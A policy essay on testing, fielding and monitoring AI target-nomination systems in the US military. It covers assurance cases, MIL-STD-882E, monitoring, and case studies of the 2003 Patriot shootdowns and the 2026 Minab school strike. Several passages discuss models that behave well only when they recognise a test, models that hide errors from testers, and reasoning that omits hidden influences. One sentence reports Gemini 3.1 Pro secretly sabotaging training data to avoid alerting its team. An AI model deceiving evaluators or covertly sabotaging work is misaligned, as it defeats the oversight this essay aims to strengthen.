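Optimists argue that AI takes over routine work and leaves people more time for difficult decisions. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* describes an ideal in which software handles technical detail while people concentrate on matters such as compliance with the law of war. *Prediction and Judgment*, an article in the journal International Security, argues that as AI makes prediction easier, good data and clear human judgement become more valuable. According to Defense One, the head of US Central Command says AI can do in seconds work that used to take planners hours or days.

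Commanders determine whether reviewers get the time that the software saves. CSIS cites exercises in which a 20-person team using Maven matched a 2,000-person cell. If the team handled as many targets as the cell, each target received about 99% less staff time. Some of the lost time was surely drudgery, but such a team gains time for judgement only if commanders keep more staff than the software requires or limit the number of targets.

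They may instead ask for more targets. Shereshevsky illustrates this with a human team that finds 100 lawful targets in a year and an AI system that generates 50 a day, about 180 times as many. He argues that armed forces have often held back partly because they lacked the capacity to attack everything the law allowed, and that AI removes this restraint even if every strike is lawful. He presents this as theory rather than an empirical finding, and leaves open whether armies without such systems would cause much less destruction.

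Some evidence from medicine suggests that AI can improve decisions without saving time. *AI Consilium* describes a randomised trial in which physicians using GPT-4 scored higher on patient-care tasks but took longer over them. An army that expects both better decisions and a tenfold increase in targets needs evidence that it can have both. DoD could begin by recording how many minutes reviewers spend on each target and how many planted errors they catch, with and without Maven.

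## Deciding whether to field, and when to test again

Tests produce separate results for the model, the analysts who check its output and the conditions in which they work. The official who decides on fielding has to judge whether these results together support the conclusion that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. An assurance case is a structured argument for that conclusion, backed by evidence.

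### An assurance case for the nomination system

The case starts with a claim specific enough to be proven wrong. For the target-nomination system, the claim could be that one version of the model, running on one type of computer, is acceptably safe to use within its operating envelope for 30 days. This claim depends on five smaller ones. The results in the table are hypothetical.

| Claim | Argument | Evidence | Weakest link |
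|---|---|---|---|
| The system nominates a protected site at most once in 10,000 nominations | Only the 2% of possible targets near such sites can cause this error, and there the system errs at most once in 200 cases | 598 cases near protected sites, no errors | Enemy crews can park more launchers beside clinics |
| Analysts reject at least 90% of those errors | Planted errors are as hard to spot as the model's own | 29 planted errors, all caught | The analysts and the model may rely on the same faulty database |
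| The model pursues the intended aim | It drops a target when a blurred recent image contradicts a sharp old one, even if nothing suggests a test | 299 varied image pairs, no errors; repeat runs with and without a note announcing a test | The tests cover only the wrong aims that somebody thought of |
| The system stays inside its operating envelope | Separate software blocks nominations outside the region and the permitted hours | Tests at every boundary | That software cannot recognise a new enemy tactic |
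| Troops are using the version that testers examined | The programme compares a digital fingerprint of the installed files with the tested ones | A log of daily comparisons | A supplier that runs the model on its own servers can change it unseen |

The main claim fails if any of the five supporting claims is false, so the official cannot be more confident in it than in the least certain of the five. An official who is 60% sure that the model pursues the intended aim can be at most 60% sure of the main claim, however many images the testers add. Small doubts also accumulate, so with 95% confidence in each of the five claims, confidence in all of them together could be as low as 75%.

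The last column helps a programme decide what to do next. For example, planting more errors would add little support for the second claim, while a separate register of clinics would address its weakest link.

Assurance cases can become a formality. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. In his official review in 2009, Charles Haddon-Cave concluded that the people who prepared the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, largely because they assumed the Nimrod was already safe. The nomination system's assurance case therefore needs a critic who has no stake in fielding the system and who looks for evidence that each claim is false.

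### The safety standard and who must sign

Even a sound case leaves some residual risk, which a named official must accept. DoD's system safety standard, MIL-STD-882, helps determine how senior that official must be. The Department of Defense (2012) published the current edition, MIL-STD-882E, and amended it in September 2023. DeLuca and Vega (2024) report that by October 2024 a working group had found 62 gaps in it and was considering a new edition. The Department of the Air Force's (2026) safety supplement from May, *DAFI91-202_AFMCSUP_AEDCSUP*, still refers to edition E.

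Engineers rate each hazard by severity and probability. A hazard is Catastrophic if it could kill someone or cost at least $10 million, and Critical if it could cause permanent partial disability or put three people in hospital. It is Marginal if it could injure someone enough to miss a day of work, and Negligible if the injury would be less serious than that. The table uses the standard's example figures for probability.

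| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent (1 in 10 or more) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable (1 in 100 to 1 in 10) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional (1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100) | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote (1 in 1 million to 1 in 1,000) | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable (below 1 in 1 million) | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

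Under DoD policy, only the head of acquisition for the service or agency can accept a High risk. A program executive officer, who oversees a group of programmes, can accept a Serious one, and the programme manager can accept Medium and Low ones. A representative of the users must agree before anyone accepts a High or Serious risk. The standard defines an acceptable risk as one that the appropriate official is willing to accept without further safeguards, so it sets no limit on how much risk that official may accept.

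Suppose analysts catch 90% of the nomination system's protected-site errors and commanders strike every target the analysts approve. One nomination in 100,000 then leads to a strike on a protected site. That probability is Remote when measured per nomination, so the risk is Serious. But the standard describes probability over the life of an item, and at 100 nominations a day the chance of at least one such strike in a year is about 31%. On that measure the hazard is Frequent and the risk High, so an engineer can change who has to sign by choosing the unit of measurement. Twenty headquarters using copies of the system would together make about seven such strikes a year on average.

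The categories are also coarse. A strike that kills one person and one that starts a war are both Catastrophic, and Remote covers a thousandfold range of probabilities. According to a 2005 presentation to NDIA, the US defence industry's association, the one-in-a-million threshold came from a committee that found the figure "unapproachable".

### When nobody knows the probability

Testers would need about three million clean cases to show that a deadly hazard is Improbable. An engineer might rate it Improbable without that evidence. This would lower the risk rating from Serious to Medium, and a programme manager with a deadline could then accept the risk alone.

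For ordinary software, the standard replaces probability with the degree of control the software has, on the grounds that engineers cannot estimate a program's chance of failure from historical data.

| Control category | What the software does | Work required if a failure could kill | Risk if that work is incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | Controls dangerous equipment with no chance for anyone to step in | Analyse requirements, architecture, design and code; test safety in depth | High |
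| Semi-autonomous | Controls dangerous equipment but leaves time for an independent safeguard to act | The same | High |
| Redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that something else must complete, or informs critical decisions, with several independent safeguards | The same, except for the code analysis | Serious |
| Influential | Informs decisions, but nobody has to act to prevent an accident | Analyse requirements and architecture; test safety in depth | Medium |
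| No safety impact | Has no influence on safety | None | None |

The last column is useful for AI because it treats missing evidence as a risk. Analysing a neural network's code does not reveal how the network identifies targets. A programme that applied the rule strictly to an autonomous weapon using such a network would therefore have to record a High risk and take it to the head of acquisition.

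The nomination system is harder to place. Analysts have to reject wrong targets to prevent an accident, so it doesn't fit the Influential category. Its programme may still choose that category because an analyst makes the decision, and the programme manager could then accept the risk. The Redundant category fits only if there are several independent safeguards. If analysts approve almost everything, the software in effect chooses the targets and belongs nearer the top of the table. The programme should measure how often analysts catch wrong targets before it picks a category.

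Army safety engineers have looked for a method better suited to AI. In *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Enabled Mission Software Applications*, Mutuel (2024) warns that existing hazard analyses may not suit systems with uncertain uses. She proposes adding system-theoretic process analysis, in which engineers list every action that a person or program can take to control the system, then ask what would happen if that person or program failed to take the action, took it when it was dangerous, mistimed it, or kept it up for too long or too short a time. This can reveal hazards that arise even when nothing breaks, which makes it useful for misalignment. For example, a model that nominates a clinic as a target because it has learned the wrong aim may be working exactly as it did in training. The method generates test cases but no probabilities, and Mutuel calls it an incomplete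 solution.

MIL-STD-882E also binds a contractor only if the contract requires it. When DoD rents a commercial model, there may be no requirement for anyone to rate its hazards this way.

### Limits that reduce the dependence on tests

The expected number of errors is the failure rate multiplied by the number of chances to fail. Reducing the nomination system's output from 100 nominations a day to 10 therefore lowers expected errors as much as cutting the model's failure rate tenfold, and it needs no further tests. The drawback is also easy to see, since commanders lose up to 90 nominations a day.

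Programmes can also restrict the conditions in which a system may be used. If the tests near towns were weak, the official could approve the system for open farmland only. A small piece of conventional software can then enforce the limits by blocking any target that is outside the approved area, nominated at night, or supported only by evidence more than six hours old. These rules work equally well against unreliability and misalignment because they don't depend on why the model chose a target. But this kind of block, called an interlock, is independent of the model only if it has its own data as well as its own code.

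Weapons can carry further safeguards. *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status* (Hales, 2023) describes a DoD plan to reduce civilian harm that listed three features, which would let crews abort a strike after launch, reduce the size of the explosion or make a weapon safe. The 2023 amendment to MIL-STD-882E followed that plan, according to Hales. It added a definition of civilian harm and an instruction for programmes to identify any requirements for reducing it. None of the changes Hales lists altered the severity categories.

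A staged release limits how many people a fault can affect. The nomination system could first run for 30 days in shadow mode, making nominations that nobody acts on. That would yield 3,000 cases from real operations, enough to support a limit of 1 error in 1,000 if experts judge them all correct. One headquarters out of twenty could then use the system before the rest. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a trial could still pass both stages, and an enemy has little reason to reveal a new decoy until forces rely on the system.

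Operators also need to be able to switch the system off, but somebody has to notice the fault first. At 340 targets a day, a fault that goes unnoticed for six hours affects about 85 targets. Once the system is off, the headquarters needs another way to work. A small team that depends on Maven cannot take over the software's workload by hand, and a commander in the middle of a battle may prefer a faulty system to none. Switching the system off can also be dangerous if it is shooting down incoming missiles. Units should therefore rehearse the shutdown and record how much they can do without the AI.

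### Whether delay costs more than imperfect alignment

Hegseth's claim that delay is the greater danger is a comparison of expected losses. Let p be the chance that a system has a serious hidden fault, and D the loss if it enters service with one. Further testing takes T months and finds a share d of such faults in time to fix them. Each month without the system costs c. The expected losses are then

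Field now: pD

Test first: cT + p(1 − d)D

Testing first is better when pdD is greater than cT. The examples below use invented numbers and count soldiers' and civilians' lives equally, which is a moral choice.

| | Urgent need, contained fault | Little urgency, fault in every copy |
|---|---|---|
| Loss per month of delay (c) | 20 lives | 1 life |
| Months of testing (T) | 3 | 3 |
| Chance of a hidden fault (p) | 10% | 10% |
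| Share of faults that testing finds (d) | 50% | 50% |
| Loss if a faulty system enters service (D) | 100 lives | 1,000 lives |
| Expected loss if fielded now | 10 lives | 100 lives |
| Expected loss if tested first | 65 lives | 53 lives |

The chance of misalignment is the same in both examples, but the better choice is different. In the urgent case, fielding now would be better even if a fault were certain, because the delay would lead to 60 deaths and testing would prevent only 50. In the other case, testing first is better whenever the chance of a fault exceeds 0.6%. So Hegseth's rule could be right for one of the memo's lead projects and wrong for another.

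A rival's speed affects c. During a war, people may die each month that troops go without better missile warning. In peacetime, a delay matters mainly if it gives the rival a lead that lasts until fighting starts. When a programme updates a model, troops can keep using the old version while testers examine the new one, so c is only the difference between the two versions.

D depends on whether people can reverse the damage and how many copies fail together. If operators notice a fault within a day and restore the old version, the loss may be small. But they cannot undo a strike on a clinic, or one that draws another country into the war. If every headquarters runs the same model, a single fault can appear in all of them at once. An official may reasonably give a small chance of 1,000 deaths more weight than the expected number of deaths suggests, because an army can absorb steady losses more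 easily than a sudden disaster.

Failures can also make users lose trust in a system, which is why Kane and Chaudhry expect rushed testing to backfire. If troops abandon the system for L months after a failure, D increases by cL. This makes little difference in the urgent example, where testing first is the better choice only if troops would abandon the system for more than 55 months.

The strongest argument for speed is that officials underestimate c. A wrong strike may lead to an inquiry, but nobody investigates the death of a soldier whose warning system was still in testing. People and old software also make mistakes, so a new system should be compared with the current error rate, not with perfection. If laboratory tests find few of the faults that matter in war, waiting for test results gains little. The Department of War memo adds that commercial models are becoming "smarter and more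 robust every day", so keeping an old one has risks too. Rivals may not wait either, and Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, reports that DoD's top AI officer answered calls for a slowdown by saying that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach".

This argument is persuasive for defensive systems in a war already under way, and for software whose mistakes show quickly. It is less persuasive for target nomination. Weak tests are a reason to field a system early only if using it reveals the faults the tests missed. But a model that has learned to produce convincing evidence may hide its errors from users as well as testers.

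Testing need not take as long as the examples assume. *The New Iron Triangle*, by ARI, an advocacy group for AI regulation, cites Kessel Run, a US Air Force software unit that put developers, security staff and operators in one team and delivered war-planning software within months. The Navy, by contrast, postponed early experiments on its Littoral Combat Ship to save time, and began retiring the ships after less than a decade. Both examples support testing during development instead of at the end. Neither involved a model whose reasoning engineers could not inspect, so they do not show how quickly a programme can test such a model.

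### Whether AI targeting reduced harm in Somalia

The case for speed assumes that AI improves targeting. If it also spares civilians, delay means more of them die as well, but there is little evidence on whether it does. Shabibi made one of the few attempts to look for an effect, in the November 2026 analysis for Airwars. He compared alleged US strikes in Somalia in the two years before Maven's image recognition arrived there in December 2017 with those in the two years after.

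Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026) relays figures showing that strikes rose from 64 to 153 and the minimum number of civilian deaths from 25 to 79. Most of the increase in deaths came from the increase in strikes, but deaths per strike also rose by about a third, from 0.39 to 0.52. The share of strikes with reports of dead or injured civilians rose from about 1 in 7 to more than 1 in 5. With so few strikes, a difference of that size would arise by chance roughly one time in four.

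These numbers do not support the claim that Maven made strikes safer for civilians, but they do not show that it made them more dangerous. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump had declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". After that, commanders no longer needed near certainty that a strike would spare civilians, and lower-ranking officers could approve strikes. Either change could have raised both the number of strikes and the deaths per strike. The analysis has no comparison group, such as a similar region with the new rules but without Maven.

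Shabibi also could not tell which strikes used AI, and even the US military may not know. *Airwars' The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) quotes a spokesperson saying the military has "no way of knowing" whether it used AI in specific strikes.

The death counts are uncertain too. The Intercept's *New Data Shows the U.S. Military Is Severely Undercounting Civilian Casualties* (2020) reports that by February 2020 the US command for Africa had acknowledged two civilian deaths in Somalia, while Airwars estimated between 71 and 139 since 2007. The two periods in the new analysis add up to at least 104 deaths, more than the minimum of 91 that Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* gives for the whole campaign since 2007. That minimum covers only strikes that US forces declared or probably carried out, so the new total presumably includes less certain cases. The Bureau of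 Investigative Journalism also gathered much of the data from before 2019, so the way the data were collected may have changed during the second period.

Maven's first models detected objects correctly less than 30% of the time in unfamiliar terrain and difficult conditions, according to Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, which Bot Mutiny cites at second hand. The figure may not apply to Somalia, because developers first trained the models on drone footage from there. Palantir says Maven's technology is critical to protecting civilians, but gives no figures in its quoted reply.

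Somalia also shows a danger of staged release. Maven's integration lead told Manson that the country was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known wars, and Manson writes that the operational risks of a mistake there "weren't as high". The risks may have been lower for the US military, but Somali civilians bore much of them.

### The 30-day rule and what an update invalidates

Hegseth's memo makes deployment within 30 days of public release a primary criterion for buying models, and calls for rapid updates "across all echelons". Unless a supplier gives testers early access, testing, security approval and installation all have to fit within those 30 days.

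DoD has sometimes taken longer. Konkel and Kelley (2026) reported in *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in 'early July', OpenAI says* that OpenAI expected ChatGPT to join GenAI.mil, the department's portal for commercial chatbots, in early July 2026. Tucker (2026) reported in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* that it arrived on August 31 after months of security testing. Adding a supplier is a bigger job than updating a model, so this delay does not show that 30 days is impossible. But DoD held back a tool for unclassified work until it was satisfied with the tool's security, and no public rule requires a similar wait for evidence of alignment.

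Updating the model invalidates much of the assurance case. MIL-STD-882E ties the risk of fielding to "a specified hardware/software configuration", so an official who accepted the risk of one model has not accepted the risk of its successor. Testers have to retest the model and also measure again how often analysts catch its mistakes, because the new model's mistakes may be harder to spot. Most of the test results for the separate blocking software still apply.

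Smaller changes can matter as much, such as rewriting the model's standing instructions, connecting it to another document database or compressing it to run on a cheaper computer. The programme should test the model again after any of these changes, even though the supplier might still call it the same version.

Testers can check an update quickly with a regression suite, a stored set of cases with known answers that they run on every version. They should compare individual cases as well as totals. Suppose the old model fails 50 cases out of 10,000 and the new one fails 40, but 30 of those 40 are cases the old one got right. Analysts who had learned the old model's weaknesses would be unprepared for these new failures. The overall improvement could also be luck, since the new model fixed 40 cases and broke 30.

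A test suite becomes less useful over time because suppliers may train on its cases or choose whichever version does best on them, and because the enemy will change tactics. Testers therefore need to keep some cases secret and add new ones from recent operations. A clean regression run can justify a limited release while the longer tests continue, but it cannot replace them.

### Monitoring and incident reports

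Conditions in the field may change even if the model stays the same, which engineers call drift. Most of the ten projects in GAO's survey planned continuous monitoring, but monitoring is useful only if somebody decides beforehand which numbers should trigger an alarm. For the nomination system, the programme could monitor errors and also inputs, such as the share of targets near protected sites.

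Drift is quick to detect when errors are frequent. At the tolerated rate of 1 in 100, the system will use stale data about seven times a week. If the programme investigates any week with 13 or more cases, about one week in 37 will be a false alarm. If the error rate doubled, about 64% of weeks would trigger an investigation.

Rare errors are harder to monitor. The system may nominate a protected site once in 100 days and still meet its specification. If the programme raises an alarm after two such errors in 30 days, there will be a false alarm in about 4% of months. A tenfold increase in the error rate would trigger the alarm about 80% of the time, but by the end of the month the supplier may have released another model. Twenty headquarters that pooled their reports would detect the increase much sooner, because their combined errors would rise from one every five days to two a day.

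These calculations count only the errors that people notice. A second team should therefore check a random sample of approved targets against independent sources. Otherwise, an error the analyst misses will not appear in the figures until after a strike.

Pooling also requires a common incident report. It should record the model version, the evidence the model used, its nomination, the analyst's decision and what happened next. Errors that people caught in time should be reported too. If a force cannot tell whether a strike involved AI, it cannot calculate the AI's failure rate or notice that two accidents came from the same version.

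### Criteria for withdrawal

Under Hegseth's memo, DoD is to decide which AI tools to fund and which to retire mainly by how much people use them and how they affect missions. These measures would remove unpopular software, but a system that produces many targets and occasionally nominates a clinic as a target could score well on both.

The programme should set separate safety criteria before fielding, when nobody yet depends on the system. If an analyst misses even one nomination of a protected site, the programme could suspend nominations near such sites until investigators understand why. It could withdraw the version in use after two protected-site nominations within 30 days, whether or not analysts caught them. It could do the same if there is evidence that the model behaves differently when it recognises a test, or that the supplier changed it without notice. The criteria should also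 cover who may restore the system and what new evidence that person needs.

The official who accepted the residual risk should receive these reports, but a local commander must be able to suspend the system without waiting for permission. Both need a working alternative, and a programme can return to the previous version only if the supplier still offers it or DoD holds a copy. A model can become unavailable for reasons other than a fault, as when DoD replaced Claude in Maven after a contract dispute. Testers must also check the older version against current conditions, because the enemy may have changed tactics since they last approved it.

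## Finding the cause of a failure: Patriot in 2003 and Minab in 2026

After a serious failure, investigators should find the cause before anyone puts the system back into use, because a wrong diagnosis leads to a useless repair. If the target-nomination system proposed a clinic because a database listed the building as a barracks, retraining the model would leave the database error in place.

### The records an inquiry needs

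Suppose the nomination system has contributed to a strike on a clinic. Investigators would need five kinds of record.

| Record | What to save | What it helps investigators establish |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | A digital fingerprint of the files, the standing instructions and the settings that control randomness | Whether they are examining the system that failed |
| Inputs | Images, reports and database entries as they stood at the time | Whether the evidence was already wrong when it reached the model |
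| Outputs | The nomination, its rank, the alternatives and any warning on the screen | Whether the model erred, or gave a warning that people overlooked |
| Operator actions | Which documents the analyst opened, for how long, and what the analyst changed | Whether the review was a real check |
| Approvals | Who approved the strike, when, under which orders and on what information | Who could have stopped it |

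Inputs are the easiest records to lose because many databases keep only the latest entry. Once somebody corrects "barracks" to "clinic", nobody can show what the analyst saw. The system therefore has to save its own copy of the inputs with each nomination. Its clocks also have to match those of the drones and headquarters, or investigators may not be able to tell whether a warning arrived before or after the approval.

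The unit under investigation should not be able to alter these records. The supplier must also keep the model, since a programme that replaces its model every 30 days could retire the faulty version before an inquiry starts. A spokesperson told Airwars that the US military cannot tell whether it used AI in specific strikes, so US forces are some way from this standard.

With complete records, investigators can replay the case, change one input at a time and run each version many times. If the system nominates the clinic in 92 of 100 replays with the original database entry and in 3 of 100 with a corrected one, the entry was the main cause. If correcting the entry makes no difference, but removing a message from an impatient commander does, the model may have learned to produce the answers commanders want. A replay is also a test, so a model that detects it may behave differently than it did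 in service.

### Why a model's own explanation is weak evidence

Investigators could also ask a language model why it nominated the clinic. It would answer fluently, but it produces an explanation the same way it produces any other text, so the explanation may not describe the computation that produced the nomination. The model may instead construct a plausible reason from the transcript, as an outsider would.

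The reasoning a model writes before it answers can be incomplete too. Turpin and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, gave models sample questions in which the right answer was always option A. The models became more likely to choose A on new questions even when it was wrong, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. Their written reasoning almost never mentioned the pattern and gave other reasons for the wrong answer.

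*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a similar test of newer models. The researchers added hints to questions and looked at cases where the hint had changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged using the hint in 25% of these cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Later models have replaced both and may acknowledge hints more often, but an inquiry would have to measure the version that failed before assuming so.

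A model's written reasoning is still worth saving. When Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly replaced approved training data with zeros, it wrote that cancelling the job openly would alert the team, which was good evidence of intent. Models often leave out what influenced them, so finding an improper motive in the reasoning is more informative than finding none. Investigators can also use the reasoning to decide which inputs to change in a replay.

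### The Tornado

Patriot is an American system that shoots down missiles and aircraft. Its radar tracks objects, and its software classifies them largely by how they move. The crew can decide whether to fire at each one, or set the system to fire by itself. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft and killed three airmen. Programmers had written Patriot's rules by hand, so investigators did not have to interpret a neural network.

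On March 23, 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait. According to the board of inquiry findings that Britain's Ministry of Defence published in May 2004, a Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when its radar picked up the Tornado. The software classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and the symbol on the screen indicated that it was coming straight at the battery. Programmers had based the classification rules on anti-radiation missiles from around the world, which made the rules very broad. The board thought the rules should have reflected the weapons Iraq was known to have.

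The battery then sent an identification signal, a coded radio query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. The board thought the Tornado's equipment had probably lost power without warning its crew. All coalition aircraft also shared a second, unencrypted signal, but the battery did not have the codes for it loaded. A complete power failure would have prevented a reply to either signal, so the missing codes made a difference only if some of the Tornado's equipment still worked.

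The crew had little other information. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The board believed the crew would have been more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly if they had had more complete information about the air traffic.

The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. They had been trained to react quickly and trust the system, and their training had focused on generic threats instead of false alarms. They fired, and both men in the Tornado died. The board concluded that if the crew had waited, the Tornado would probably have changed its flight path and the software would have reclassified it. The board also found that the crew had followed the rules of engagement for self-defence.

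### The F/A-18

On April 2, another Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 fighter near Karbala, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, reconstructs the event in *Army of None* (2018). Several Patriot radars were operating close together, and interference between them probably produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. The battery was set to engage ballistic missiles automatically, but its launchers were on standby, which kept it from firing. When ordered to bring the launchers to readiness, the crew did so, apparently without realising that this removed the last barrier to firing. The system fired at the false track, and its interceptors hit White's aircraft.

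The software and the crew had each done roughly what their instructions required. Because nobody in the battery had made a separate decision to fire, investigators could not have found the cause by asking the operators why they chose to attack. They had to examine how the automatic setting, the standby setting and the order interacted.

### What earlier tests had shown

The Defense Science Board, a panel of outside experts that advises DoD, published a summary of its Patriot review in January 2005. The panel credited Patriot with success against all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles it engaged. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the campaign, more than 4,000 for each of those missiles. Designers had made Patriot largely automatic to cope with heavy missile attacks, and the panel judged this a poor fit for a campaign with so many friendly aircraft. It recommended giving operators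 more control.

The panel also found that the identification signals had performed very poorly, and that many training exercises had already shown this. It was puzzled that nobody had fixed the fault. John Hawley, a psychologist who studied Patriot for the US Army, wrote that operational tests had exposed the software's tendency to misclassify tracks, but neither software upgrades nor operator training had adequately dealt with it.

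Random trials would have been a poor way to estimate the risk. There were about 60 Patriot batteries in the region, and the panel estimated that they might have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. Two shootdowns in a million observations would be a rate of 1 in 500,000, and ruling out a higher rate would take about 1.5 million trials without a failure. A few well-chosen trials would have been more useful. Testers could have flown friendly aircraft towards a battery along normal return routes with their identification equipment switched off, and counted how often the software labelled them as missiles. To test the F/A-18 case, they could have run several radars side by side and, without live missiles, rehearsed the order to bring launchers to readiness.

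Of the report's four sources of failure, two contributed to the Tornado case: wrong input data and unreliability. The system received no identification reply from the aircraft, and then its overly broad rules led it to classify the aircraft as a missile. In the F/A-18 case, the wrong input was a false track, and the software also erred by accepting it. Neither case involved misalignment, because the software was directed at its designers' goal of protecting the battery and the people around it. There is no evidence that Iraq interfered with either system.

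No one is publicly known to have been prosecuted for either shootdown. British investigators found causes in software, training, communications and procedures, including faults that the Patriot crew could not have fixed that night.

### How the school in Minab became a target

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli campaign against Iran, two American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The building had once been part of a compound belonging to the navy of Iran's Revolutionary Guard.

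The most detailed account of what went wrong comes from a Bloomberg investigation published in September, which cites officials involved in an unpublished DoD review. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) relays its findings. By 2017, walls and separate entrances appear to have cut the school off from the base. A satellite image from 2018 showed painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. An analyst noticed the changes in 2019, but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main military intelligence database. The correction therefore did not reach the people who chose targets, whereas the earlier explanation was that intelligence staff had missed the school.

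Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) describes the preliminary finding that the New York Times published in March. According to that finding, US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, had relied on coordinates held by the Defense Intelligence Agency, whose records still treated the building as belonging to the compound.

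Nobody has published the nomination. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, explains how such a target normally reaches a commander. A fixed site like the Minab compound would have been a "deliberate target", which planners choose in advance, and would probably have come from a list the US has built up over decades. Central Command maintains the list, and military lawyers examine it. If anyone had identified the building as a school, planners would have removed it from the list.

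Reviewers normally check targets again 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If something looks odd, they can request a computer-vision comparison of old and new satellite images. Albergotti's sources did not know whether anyone requested one for Minab. Without it, a reviewer with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the entry. According to Bloomberg, no official responsible for preventing civilian harm reviewed the site.

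The missiles struck during the school day. UN investigators counted seven detonation points across the school and the neighbouring base, according to YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes in strikes on Minab* (2026). The first missile to hit the school struck the lower floor. Shortly afterwards, the second struck the upper floor, where children had moved.

### The death toll

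The most detailed count, from the local prosecutor, is 156 dead, according to Crust News: 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and an unborn child. Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026) reports similar figures from the UN mission, with more than 150 dead, about 120 of them children.

Other totals are higher. Iranian state media reported 168 dead, according to *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, an Associated Press story in Gulf News, which adds that there has been no final count. Erfan gives a range of 150 to 175 deaths across reports and, citing Bloomberg, at least 123 children. Three more children were missing and presumed dead, which may explain the difference between 120 and 123. Global News relayed an early statement by a separate UN panel that more than 160 children had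 died, but later counts do not support that number. Casualty figures often change as rescuers identify remains, and outside investigators could not visit the site to check the figures.

### Human error or overreliance on AI

Journalists initially asked whether AI had chosen the school. Albergotti reported in March that people were to blame, but Bloomberg reported in September that AI had played a larger role.

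| | Albergotti, March 2026 | Bloomberg, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who supplied the account | Former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign | Officials involved in DoD's unpublished review |
| Source of the error | Analysts missed changes in satellite images and public information about the school, or failed to record them | Old imagery and an outdated entry; a correction from 2019 went into an unconnected system |
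| Part played by AI | AI would have been unlikely to make this error and might have caught it | Staff relied on the Maven Smart System to do hours of work in minutes, and some expected it to flag stale intelligence |
| Part played by staffing | None mentioned | Central Command's civilian-harm team had shrunk from ten people to one |

The accounts agree that old data led planners to the wrong building, but disagree about why nobody corrected the error in time. Albergotti argues that using AI to examine the imagery more closely, or simply searching the internet, could have prevented the strike. That may be right, but Maven was already in use and did not flag the problem. Software that can find such an error only helps if someone has assigned it to check.

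"Overreliance on AI" can mean several things, each needing a different fix. Maven might have proposed the school as a target on its own, but no public evidence shows that it did, and the building was probably already on the target list. Staff might have assumed that Maven checked the age of its intelligence, and Bloomberg reported that some Central Command personnel expected it to. Commanders might also have used the time Maven saved to strike more targets, leaving less time to examine each one. This is plausible too, given that there were more than 1,000 strikes on the first day.

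Palantir told Bloomberg that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in intelligence, according to Erfan. If that accurately describes what DoD bought, Maven did not malfunction at Minab, and the mistake was to run a headquarters as if Maven identified such deficiencies. A written specification listing what Maven did not check might have corrected that mistake before the war.

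The staffing cuts are better documented than their effect. Bloomberg reports that DoD, under Hegseth's orders, had cut its civilian-harm staff by about 90%, to fewer than 20 people. The Intercept (2026) reports that part of this effort, the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, shrank from 40 people to nine during 2025. But a full team at Central Command could not have examined every target closely either. If ten people each worked 12 hours a day for the last two days before the strikes, they would have had about 14 minutes for each of 1,000 targets. One person working the same hours would have had less than a minute and a half per target. The larger team could have concentrated on targets near homes and schools, and five minutes with a recent image might have been enough to notice a football pitch. The public evidence does not show whether the team would have picked out this target.

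Bloomberg's sources were closer to the evidence than Albergotti's, and they spoke after investigators had done most of their work. Albergotti largely describes how targeting is supposed to work. But Bloomberg's sources are anonymous officials, and some may prefer to blame budget cuts or software rather than their colleagues. Erfan's headline overstates the findings by saying that DoD blamed AI for the strike. The article lists AI as one of three contributing failures.

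### What the UN mission established

In September 2026 the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack at Minab. The UN Human Rights Council first appointed the mission's independent experts in 2022 to investigate Iran's repression of protesters. Its chair, Sara Hossain, told the council that the whole report drew on interviews with 73 witnesses, satellite images, videos, photographs, expert advice and 75 documents from the Iranian government (UN Geneva's *HRC 63- Human Rights in Iran* (2026)). The investigators had no access to Iran, and Hossain said further investigation was needed.

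The mission concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact. This rules out some technical explanations, such as a missile that went off course or a blast that spread from the base next door. It does not show that planners knew the building was a school, since a Tomahawk can accurately hit a building that its operators have misidentified. Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, quotes the mission citing civil society organisations that considered failures to verify the target, including reliance on outdated intelligence, the most likely explanation.

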